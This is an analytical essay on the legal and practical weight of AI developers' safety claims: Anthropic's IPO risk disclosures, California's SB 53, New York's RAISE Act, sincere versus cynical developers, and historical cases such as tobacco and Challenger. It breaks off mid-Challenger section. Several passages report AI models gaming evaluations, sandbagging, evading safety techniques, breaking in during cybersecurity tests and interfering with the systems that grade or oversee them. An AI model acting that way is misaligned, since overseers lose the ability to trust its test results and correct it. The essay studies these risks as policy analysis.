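Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared it effective on 18 November, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026), and the shares began trading the next day. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Under section 11, courts judge the registration statement by the facts on the day it became effective, so they also consider anything important that Anthropic learned between 26 October and 18 November.

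Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). One risk Anthropic lists is that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Disclosing such risks gives the company good legal protection, whatever its other motives. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, IPO expert Jay Ritter notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

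IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic warned advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic worded this carefully, writing that such concerns have been raised "both within our organization" and by outsiders, which would be true even if no executive shared them. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in thezvi that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and downplayed the danger quite a lot.

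Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If Anthropic had told investors that it believed the risk was remote, his estimate would be strong evidence that the company was insincere. A warning that AI "could" be catastrophic is consistent with his estimate, and because the estimate is public, it would be hard to argue that Anthropic hid it. Investors would also struggle to show a loss because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

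The warnings about testing are more likely to matter in court. In a draft that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic wrote that its models' potential awareness of tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni). In the October version, according to Nolan, Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

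A federal appeals court held in 2023 that Facebook could have misled investors by warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. Anthropic's warning that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" would be open to the same criticism if the company knew by 18 November that this ability had already declined. There is some reason to suspect a decline, since the models it released in November unusually often suspected that they were being tested. Anthropic could reply that it also described problems that had already happened. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the filing covers the four break-ins during cybersecurity tests, as well as incidents in which models tried to interfere with the systems that graded or oversaw them.

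Anthropic also said in the September draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and Wang and Soni noted that it did not disclose how much it was spending. Leaving out such a figure is usually legal unless a rule requires it or the omission makes another statement misleading. In a 2024 case on a related rule, Justice Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them that he had dessert. Only the second child tells a half-truth, as Anthropic would have done if it had boasted of heavy safety spending and left out a tiny total.

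The draft contained a real opinion, that building safe AI is a collective responsibility and "the market will reward it". Under *Omnicare*, a company that sincerely believed this would not be liable merely because customers turned out not to care. It could be liable if it had surveyed customers, learned that they would not pay for safety, and kept this to itself. Admitting that returns are unclear makes the opinion legally safer because it warns investors not to rely on it too heavily.

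### What could make "our safeguards are adequate" misleading?

Suppose a developer writes in its registration statement, "We believe our safeguards are adequate." The developer sincerely believes this, but the safeguards fail. Whether the sentence was misleading depends on what the developer left out.

| Fact the developer left out | Was the sentence misleading? |
|---|---|
| Nobody had tested the safeguards against a determined attacker | Probably, because investors would assume that somebody had, just as they would assume that Omnicare had asked a lawyer |
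| The developer's own testers thought the safeguards inadequate, and executives overruled them | Probably, because this resembles ignoring legal advice |
| The models often recognised safety tests and behaved better in them | Probably, if the developer's belief rested mainly on those tests |
| One junior researcher had doubts that six senior colleagues did not share | Probably not |

Anthropic ran contractors' conversations without its biological weapons filters. This case is harder because a developer can't disclose a gap it doesn't know about. But investors might reasonably assume that a company that calls its safeguards adequate has checked where they are switched on. If the company never checked, that is the fact it omitted, and not knowing about the gap would not excuse the omission.

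Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. It also considered "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer that knew of these possibilities and cited only its good test results would mislead investors about the basis for its opinion, even if it sincerely held that opinion.

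According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Alongside such warnings, a statement like "we believe our safeguards are adequate" would be much less likely to mislead investors, though they might be unsure what "adequate" meant.

The law is more lenient about claims made outside a registration statement. Investors who sue over an essay or interview generally have to use Rule 10b-5, which requires them to prove that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. Anthropic might therefore owe nothing for an honest mistake in an essay by Amodei, even though the same mistake in its registration statement would cost it dearly. Courts also tend to dismiss vague claims of virtue as "puffery" that no reasonable investor relies on. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center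 for AI Safety published a statement accusing the company of using its reputation for safety to win the confidence of investors, employees and the public, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. To win a lawsuit over this, investors would need to find a specific statement that misled them.

### California and New York

Investors can sue over lost money, but most people endangered by AI own no shares in the company responsible. California's SB 53 covers safety claims made to the public, and prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", according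 to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*.

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A fall in the developer's share price does not count as property damage.

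The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws with an executive order and other measures, but none was a statute as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would limit what states can require of developers, though one of its sponsors now wants it to leave stronger state laws in place.

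Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how the exception might work. It rated the risk "very low", which the company later raised to "low" because of the missing filters. The original rating would matter under SB 53 only if the error was material, which is debatable. If it was, Anthropic's good faith would be fairly easy to accept, especially since the company reported the mistake itself. The dispute would be about whether it was reasonable to rate the risk without knowing that some filters were off.

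The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, prohibited developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements in the documents it required, according to National Law Review. A careless developer that believed its own documents would not have broken this rule. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that replaced it with a ban like California's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new ban has a similar exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A false statement made sincerely is therefore excused only if it was also reasonable.

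The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million, and New York's fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. A million dollars is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at its IPO. By contrast, section 11 lets investors sue for losses caused by a misleading registration statement. If such a statement had caused the 980 million shares in the offering to fall from $83 to $63, those losses could have reached $19.6 billion. A developer therefore has far more reason to be careful about what it tells its shareholders than what it tells everyone else.

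### Why require both good faith and reasonableness?

The two conditions apply to different developers. Suppose a developer makes an important but false claim that its model is safe, and everyone who hears the claim relies on it.

| The developer | Deceit | FTC Act | "We believe" in a registration statement | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the claim after careful tests | Not liable | Deceptive | Not liable, unless it left out something important about the tests | Exempt |
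| Believed the claim without adequate tests | Not liable, unless it avoided testing on purpose | Deceptive | Liable if investors would assume it had tested | Not exempt |
| Disbelieved the claim despite good tests | Liable | Deceptive | Liable | Not exempt |

If good faith were enough to avoid liability, a developer that didn't test properly could avoid it, and developers would have less reason to test. It would also be hard to prove that a developer lacked good faith, particularly when nobody agrees whose belief counts as the company's. Executives could withhold worrying test results from the people who write the announcements, who would then sincerely believe what they wrote. Whether a claim was reasonable depends much less on what anyone believed, and a court can examine it by looking at the tests.

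If the law required only that a safety claim be reasonable, the third developer might escape liability. For example, thorough tests might find no sign that a model can help people make a biological weapon, while the chief executive has a hunch that it can. If he announces that it can't and his hunch turns out to be right, a court could still find the announcement reasonable, because a careful person with the same results might have made it. But he was trying to make people believe something he did not believe himself.

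A legislature could have made no exception for honest mistakes, as with the FTC's rule, but developers can't be certain about catastrophic risks and might then say as little as possible. When people debated this danger in the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one argued that the penalty does more good than harm as long as developers have to say something detailed about catastrophic risk anyway. SB 53 does require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't avoid the subject completely.

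The exception was also a political compromise. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists it among changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Without the audits, outsiders will find it harder to learn whether a claim was reasonable. Employees may be the best source of that information, and the law protects those who report that a large developer has made materially false or misleading statements about its framework, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

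Courts will also have to decide what is reasonable when every developer relies on tests that models can recognise. A developer could argue that it did what its competitors did. An American court rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that the owners should have provided them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

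## Is a sincere but mistaken developer less dangerous than a cynical one?

Courts mostly decide who should pay after something has gone wrong, but the rest of us want to know beforehand which developers are likely to cause a disaster. Cynical developers seem more likely to, because a company that doesn't care whether its safety claims are true will presumably make more false ones. But people watch a company more closely when they think it is cynical, and a well-meaning company can do a lot of harm while everyone trusts it.

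The danger from a safety claim depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how likely the error is to go uncaught, and how much damage an uncaught error does. Multiplying the three gives the expected damage.

### How trust can cancel out honesty

In a hypothetical case, a sincere developer's safety claims are wrong 30% of the time and a cynical developer's 50% of the time. Nobody has measured the real rates. At both companies, staff, regulators and outside researchers miss 40% of the errors. The chance that a claim is wrong and nobody catches it is then 12% for the sincere developer (30% × 40%) and 20% for the cynical one (50% × 40%).

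If people trust the sincere developer and therefore check its work less, so that 70% of its errors go uncaught, its risk rises to 21%, slightly more than the cynic's. Its advantage disappears once two-thirds of its errors go uncaught.

This doesn't make cynics safer in general. People trust a developer because it *seems* sincere, and a skilful cynic can seem sincere too.

| | Outsiders check carefully (40% uncaught) | Outsiders trust the developer (70% uncaught) |
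|---|---|---|
| Sincere developer (30% wrong) | 12% | 21% |
| Cynical developer (50% wrong) | 20% | 35% |

A sincere but mistaken developer is less dangerous than a cynical one if people trust both equally. It is more dangerous only if people trust it and have recognized that the cynical one is insincere. In either case, outsiders can reduce the risk by checking a developer's safety claims as carefully as they would if they suspected it of lying.

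Hospitals, banks and armies are also more likely to depend on a model from a company they trust, so its errors can hurt more people. If 40% of errors go uncaught at both companies, the sincere developer loses its advantage when each of its uncaught errors does more than 1.67 times as much damage as one of the cynic's. A smaller increase in damage is enough if more of the sincere developer's errors also go uncaught. If 55% of its errors go uncaught, compared with 40% of the cynic's, and each does 25% more damage, the sincere developer is slightly worse.

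In this example, the sincere developer's main advantage is that it makes fewer false claims, but that doesn't help once it has made one. All that matters then is whether anyone notices in time and how many people get hurt. So it can be sensible to prefer sincere developers and still worry more about a sincere mistake than about a lie.

A lie may even be easier to catch than a sincere mistake. If a company lies about a test result, somebody there knows the truth and could tell a journalist or a court, but nobody there can report a faulty test that everyone at the company believes works.

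### What a developer does when nobody is looking

Much of what matters in AI development happens in private. Companies use their most powerful models internally before releasing them, and no regulator watches every training run. A sincere developer thinks the danger is real, so it takes precautions even when nobody would notice their absence, which a cynical developer would not do.

Fines can make a cynical developer act more like a sincere one, but only if they are large enough. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million, and a company that skips it has a one in five chance of getting caught. A fine of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows, would cost the company $200,000 on average, so a cynic would skip the precaution. The fine would have to exceed $50 million before skipping it stopped saving money. Lawsuits and bad publicity make getting caught more expensive, but the company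 can also spend money on hiding what it did. A sincere developer might pay the $10 million with no fine at all, much as Anthropic accepts the loss of customers who find its biological filters too strict.

Sincere developers also have a reason to look for their own errors. Anthropic searched for break-ins by its models, published what it found, and later withdrew its first explanation of the break-ins. A cynical developer would have had little reason to run that search and good reason to avoid it.

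A sincere developer that searches for its own errors makes fewer false claims and catches more of the ones it makes. But the search has to be accurate as well as sincere. An honest developer influenced by motivated reasoning may search hardest where it expects good news, and its false claims could then be as common as a cynical developer's.

### Why a believer can be harder to stop

Fines for causing harm do little to deter a developer that is sure it won't cause any, because it expects never to pay them, however large they are. A cynic that suspects its model is dangerous will take the same fines seriously. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by penalising developers that skip a required test, since both kinds of developer know whether they ran it.

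A sincere developer may also keep going after the work stops being profitable. A cynical developer builds AI for the money, so it will stop if profits fall or a rule makes the work too expensive. A developer that thinks the world is safer with it at the frontier has a reason to continue at a loss, and to see the people trying to stop it as a danger to everyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical study of the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, suggests that a limited disaster might speed developers up, although many people hope that such an "AI Chernobyl" would frighten them into slowing down. In the study's model, a catastrophe is equally bad for a company whether it or a competitor causes it. Suppose a company thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely whoever wins the race. If a disaster then convinces it that a catastrophe would be twice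 as bad as it had thought, winning and losing look worse by the same amount, so the company has no new reason to slow down.

If a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% if it wins the race and 20% if a competitor does, the risk gives it a reason to speed up, because winning would make a catastrophe five percentage points less likely. The worse it expects a catastrophe to be, the stronger that reason becomes. Anthropic's leaders believe something like this about their own company. The risk would not change how hard a cynical developer without this belief races.

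The model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and it allows for a disaster bad enough to make governments change the rules. The model also doesn't fit Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 very well. After a summer of break-ins, the company called for a slower pace and put off training its next AI model, though it stayed in the race.

Sincerity also attracts people and money. Jacob Coxon says his colleagues at Anthropic feared AI but thought they had to build it themselves. Some of them might have refused to do the same work for a company they considered cynical. Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who were already worried about AI. If that support lets a developer build a more powerful model sooner, a sincere mistake about the model's safety will do more damage.

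But well-known AI founders rarely have trouble raising money and might have found it elsewhere. And if everyone who feared AI refused to work on it, only people who didn't fear it would build it.

Finally, a sincere developer can make regulation seem less urgent. Legislators who think one company has solved the problem may settle for copying its practices, or put off acting. This could be the most harmful effect, because it would leave cynical developers unregulated too. Anthropic has both supported state regulation and tried to limit it.

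### The usefulness of hypocrisy

Public pressure can make cynics behave better without making them sincere. The social theorist Jon Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". He wrote that having an audience "does not eliminate base motives, but forces and induces speakers to hide them" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity).

Elster's *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997) describes two constraints on politicians who present self-interest as principle. A politician who wants a subsidy for his own business can't say so in public, so he argues that it will help the whole country. Under the consistency constraint, he will look like an opportunist if he abandons this principle when it stops suiting him. Under the imperfection constraint, the principle must not fit his interests too perfectly, or nobody will believe that he holds it for its own sake. A hypocrite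 therefore has to choose principles that sometimes go against his interests.

If a cynical AI company says that dangerous models need strict security, journalists and competitors will notice when it releases one without that security. To appear sincere, it may also have to support a few rules that hurt its business. Such sacrifices are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity, but the public still benefits from them.

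Elster thought hypocrisy could turn into belief. People find it uncomfortable to say things they don't believe, and if they can't stop saying them, they may come to believe them. He also thought that a small group of genuinely impartial people could lead many others to imitate them out of self-interest, especially if nobody could tell who was genuine. Amodei's "race to the top" is a similar idea, and if Elster is right, it could work even if every company that copied Anthropic did so cynically.

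Insincere safety claims attract customers and staff only because some people care about safety and cynical developers have sincere ones to imitate. Elster made a similar point in an article on how countries write constitutions, noting that if nobody ever cared about the public interest, nobody would gain by appealing to it.

There is evidence against Elster's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes work by Daniel Naurin, who found that industry lobbyists in the European Union referred to their own interests more in public than in private. Nina Eliasoph found something similar among American activists, who talked about justice and the common good in private but more about themselves in public. When an AI company talks to investors, they may likewise want to hear about profits.

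A speaker can also escape the consistency constraint fairly easily by justifying a change of position. Anthropic justified dropping its 2023 promise to pause by pointing to its competitors, and many people accepted that explanation or never heard about the change. A developer that makes no safety claims avoids the constraint, since nobody can accuse it of hypocrisy.

The wish to be consistent can be bad for sincere people too. James Madison said that the delegates who wrote the American constitution met in secret partly because they would have felt obliged to defend their first opinions if they had stated them publicly. Amodei has said publicly that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability. If the evidence turned against it, he would find this harder to admit than if he had told only his colleagues.

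### Karpf on good intentions

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that independent evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries commit to common rules, and that the United States and China coordinate.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but doesn't think this is a reason to let the AI industry regulate itself. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also argues that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way.

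The embedded evaluators are his main example. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks let supervisors in because the government makes them, under threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's own funders matched the salaries, the evaluators would depend on people with a stake in the result.

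Whether evaluators are independent matters a great deal in the three-factor comparison. Good evaluators would catch more errors, while captured ones would catch few but still make the public trust the company more, and other people might stop checking. A sincere company could easily create this situation by accident, by choosing evaluators it gets on with and believing them to be independent.

Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei has only ever wanted regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, since Amodei has refused to support a ban on open-weight models. But Karpf's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. Even if Amodei's motives were perfect, he could be wrong or leave Anthropic, and the same rules would have to cover companies whose leaders Karpf trusts much less.

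Madison took a similar approach to the American constitution. Elster describes him as disinterested, yet he followed David Hume's advice to design institutions as if "every man must be supposed a knave". An honest developer spends some time and money complying with rules designed this way, but a dishonest one has almost complete freedom if the rules assume honesty.

### Does feeling virtuous make people behave worse?

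Karpf thinks good intentions are easily warped, and Ben Thompson has argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to be aggressive in business. Psychologists have studied a similar idea, moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad.

In Benoît Monin and Dale Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), people who had just had the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were more willing to say that a stereotypically male job would suit a man better. In Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin's *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), a few dozen students wrote stories about themselves. Those who had to use flattering words such as "generous" then gave an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $5.30 for those who had to use unflattering ones.

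Irene Blanken and colleagues could not reproduce the charity result in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014). In 2015 Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If we picked one person who had a moral licence and one who didn't, the first would behave worse about 59% of the time. The published studies also found larger effects than the unpublished ones, a sign that journals had favoured positive results. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the data in 2019 with two statistical corrections for this bias, one of which left a small effect and the other none.

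So moral licensing is weak support for Thompson's theory. The experiments also concern small acts within minutes of each other, while Anthropic has been making decisions about safety and business for years. But his theory doesn't depend on moral licensing. People who think they would use power better than their competitors have an ordinary reason to seek more of it, even if they don't feel that their good deeds have earned them anything.

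### Five well-meaning developers

A single sincere developer may be fairly safe even if a group of them is not. Suppose five companies, all of which want what is best for everyone, are each deciding whether to let an AI system design and train its successor without human supervision. The step is in fact harmful, and each company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe.

Each company has a 90% chance of getting the decision right, so the chance that all five do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 59%. The chance that at least one of them takes the step is therefore 41%. In general, with N companies that each have a probability p of making the mistake, it is

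1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and in a large group that member is probably too optimistic, even if no one is selfish or biased. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits. One landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking a few rabbits "could do little harm", and the rabbits ruined huge areas of farmland.

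The 41% figure depends on the companies making mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one took the step would fall towards 10%. But if the test did mislead them, more of them would take the step at once, and none would be in a good position to warn the others.

The curse is a problem for the argument that the world needs one more responsible developer. With only four companies in the example, the risk is 34%. Adding a fifth with half their error rate, 5%, raises it to about 38%. The newcomer lowers the overall risk only if its example also leads the others to cut their error rates from 10% to below about 8.8%. That isn't a large improvement, so a race to the top could justify founding the fifth company.

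Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should be less willing to act alone. The companies could share their evidence or hold a vote. If they can't communicate, each could set itself a higher standard. In one version of the model, each of four companies should go ahead only if the step looks good by at least the typical error in its estimates. Each of the five companies in the original example would have to reduce its own chance of a mistake to about 2% to bring the overall risk back down to 10%.

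Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote may be biased if only those able to take the step can vote, because this excludes some people who thought the step was a bad idea and so never prepared for it. A vote among leading AI companies would exclude everyone who had refused to start one. It would also exclude the millions of people the decision would affect, which is another reason to prefer Karpf's government regulators to an agreement among developers.

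Acting alone has often been good for the world. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it isn't clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. One commenter replied that this could be true until technology lets one person's mistake permanently affect everyone.

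The unilateralist's curse is a poor reason to discourage whistleblowers, but a much better reason for restraint in building AI. An AI employee's mistaken public warning can usually be corrected, whereas a company that mistakenly releases an uncontrollable system may have no chance to correct its mistake.

Cynical developers don't suffer from the curse in quite the same way. If the step is profitable, all five may take it even if they know it is harmful, which is worse than 41%. But a heavy enough penalty for taking the step could stop all five, because they don't sincerely believe the world needs them to go ahead.

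### Giving chalk to a doomed climber

A sincere developer might improve safety, but not enough. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety* that this could be worse than no improvement at all. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

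Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because these precautions don't increase the danger they guard against.

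The argument requires safety measures to be extremely reliable. In an invented example, AI without better safety fails early and kills 10,000 people. With better safety, AI becomes much more powerful, and a failure would kill 10 million. If the safety measures had a 99% chance of preventing that failure, an average of 100,000 people would still die. The measures would have to work more than 99.9% of the time to bring the average below 10,000.

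Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. An optimist rejects the first premise and says that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and institutions, and that each step toward near-perfect safety is harder than the last, as when a darts player aims at a smaller and smaller target. Causing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if safety usually stayed ahead of the danger, a very powerful system could do terrible harm during a brief period when it fell behind.

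Another reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is to look beyond the first failure. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village, we should save it, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. People might also learn from an early failure, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they would learn fast enough. They add that AI which seems safe may attract more funding and so bring the final disaster closer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a different reason to doubt that an early failure would help, since its model implies that companies would keep racing afterward.

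The third reply is mitigation, or limiting the damage, like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, might both prevent falls and soften them. But they think damage from a very powerful system would be extremely hard to contain, and some of it, such as deaths, would be impossible to undo.

A reader in a forum discussion of *AI Safety* objected that the main safety measure many people want is to stop building more powerful AI. The argument gives no reason against stopping. Another commenter observed that people seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising way to make AI safe. If so, the third premise is false, because developers will build equally powerful AI without safety measures.

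The third premise is more plausible for a sincere developer than for a cynical one. Anthropic held back its Mythos models until it had better safeguards, then released them. A company that behaves like this treats each new safeguard as permission to release more powerful models. If interpretability appeared to work, Anthropic might deploy systems that it would otherwise have considered too dangerous, and an error in the method would show up only in the most powerful ones. A cynical developer would have deployed those systems anyway, so better safety tools could only help.

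This doesn't mean we should deny safety tools to sincere developers. Their competitors would keep building more powerful systems, and the first premise, that a terrible failure is certain, goes well beyond the evidence. But the argument is right that safety measures can be dangerous when they are good enough to justify building a more powerful system but not good enough to make it safe. A developer can reduce this danger by deciding how powerful a system it will build before it knows how well its new safeguards perform, or by using better safeguards on existing systems without building more powerful ones.

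### When is each kind more dangerous?

A cynical developer is more dangerous when it can hide what it does, when precautions cost more than the likely penalty for skipping them, or when people mistake it for a sincere one. All three conditions are common in AI today. Companies keep their most powerful models in-house for months, SB 53's largest fine is trivial for a company worth over a trillion dollars, and outsiders can rarely be sure what executives believe.

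A sincere developer is more dangerous when people's trust in it increases the risk more than its honesty reduces it. This is most likely when honest effort does not catch the error. Sincere staff can check whether contractors' conversations have the right filters and get a reliable answer. But if they want to know whether a very capable model is hiding its aims, they may use the best interpretability tools available, find nothing, and be wrong. Outsiders can't easily correct the mistake, because they need the company's permission to examine the model's internals.

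We should therefore expect a sincere developer to be clearly safer on problems such as misuse filters and security, where a developer that cares will check its work and the checks usually catch mistakes. Its advantage is much less certain when the risk is misalignment in very powerful systems. It may be most willing to continue when it has made its worst mistake, because it would believe both that its model was safe and that the world needed the developer to win.

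## What do past cases of sincere and cynical safety claims show?

Invented figures can show how a trusted developer might do more harm than a distrusted one, but we need past cases to see how false safety claims come to light. American tobacco companies, NASA and the heart doctors of the 1980s all gave assurances that turned out to be wrong. The tobacco companies knew theirs were false, but most of the people at NASA and nearly all of the doctors seem to have believed what they said.

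Three cases chosen because they are famous cannot show whether sincere or cynical actors do more harm on average. Smoking has killed far more people than the space shuttle, but tens of millions of Americans smoked and only a few hundred people ever flew on a shuttle. A fair comparison would also have to count the safety claims that turned out to be true. The cases are more useful for learning how each error persisted and who could have caught it.

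### The tobacco companies

On 4 January 1954 a group of American tobacco companies and trade associations published an advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*. It ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated audience of 43 million, according to *TIRC Announced*, a note in an archive of industry documents. Scientists had just reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused cancer in mice. The companies replied that such experiments were not conclusive and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also promised to help pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

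The tobacco companies were right that experiments on mice can't settle what happens in people. But they dismissed the statistics on human smokers, although large studies in Britain and the United States had found in 1950 that smokers were much more likely to get lung cancer.

People inside the industry took this evidence more seriously. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed it for the company in February 1953 and wrote that studies of patients tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British tobacco scientists visited American companies and laboratories, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1963 that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. Someone at the same company wrote "Doubt is our product"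 in a 1969 memo.

A chemist's review doesn't prove what a board of directors believed, and some executives may have persuaded themselves not to believe the evidence. Yeaman's memo is harder to dismiss because he helped run the company. Yet in April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Yeaman's, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

Proving that tobacco companies were dishonest took much longer than proving that they were wrong. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The best evidence of dishonesty emerged thirty years later, after Merrell Williams, a paralegal, secretly copied thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents. A set reached a professor in California in May 1994, and lawsuits by US states then forced the industry to hand over millions more pages.

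The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. The companies argued in court that their public statements were "good faith" expressions of opinion. The US Department of Justice replied that this was untrue of their statements on both disease and addiction. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for 50 years. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' list of her findings, they began denying the link between smoking and disease in the 1950s, even though they had recognised the link in internal documents. She also wrote that they "suppressed research, they destroyed documents", as quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

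Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections and to keep their internal documents public for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006). The companies appealed and then argued over the wording, so the first corrections did not appear in newspapers until November 2017, almost 64 years after the original advertisement.

The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. Nobody knows how many of them would have quit, or never started, if the tobacco companies had published what their own staff thought about its risks.

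### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but they had stiffened in the cold.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers gave the lowest. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

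Feynman found a similar disagreement about the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of the main engines failing on a flight |
|---|---|
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

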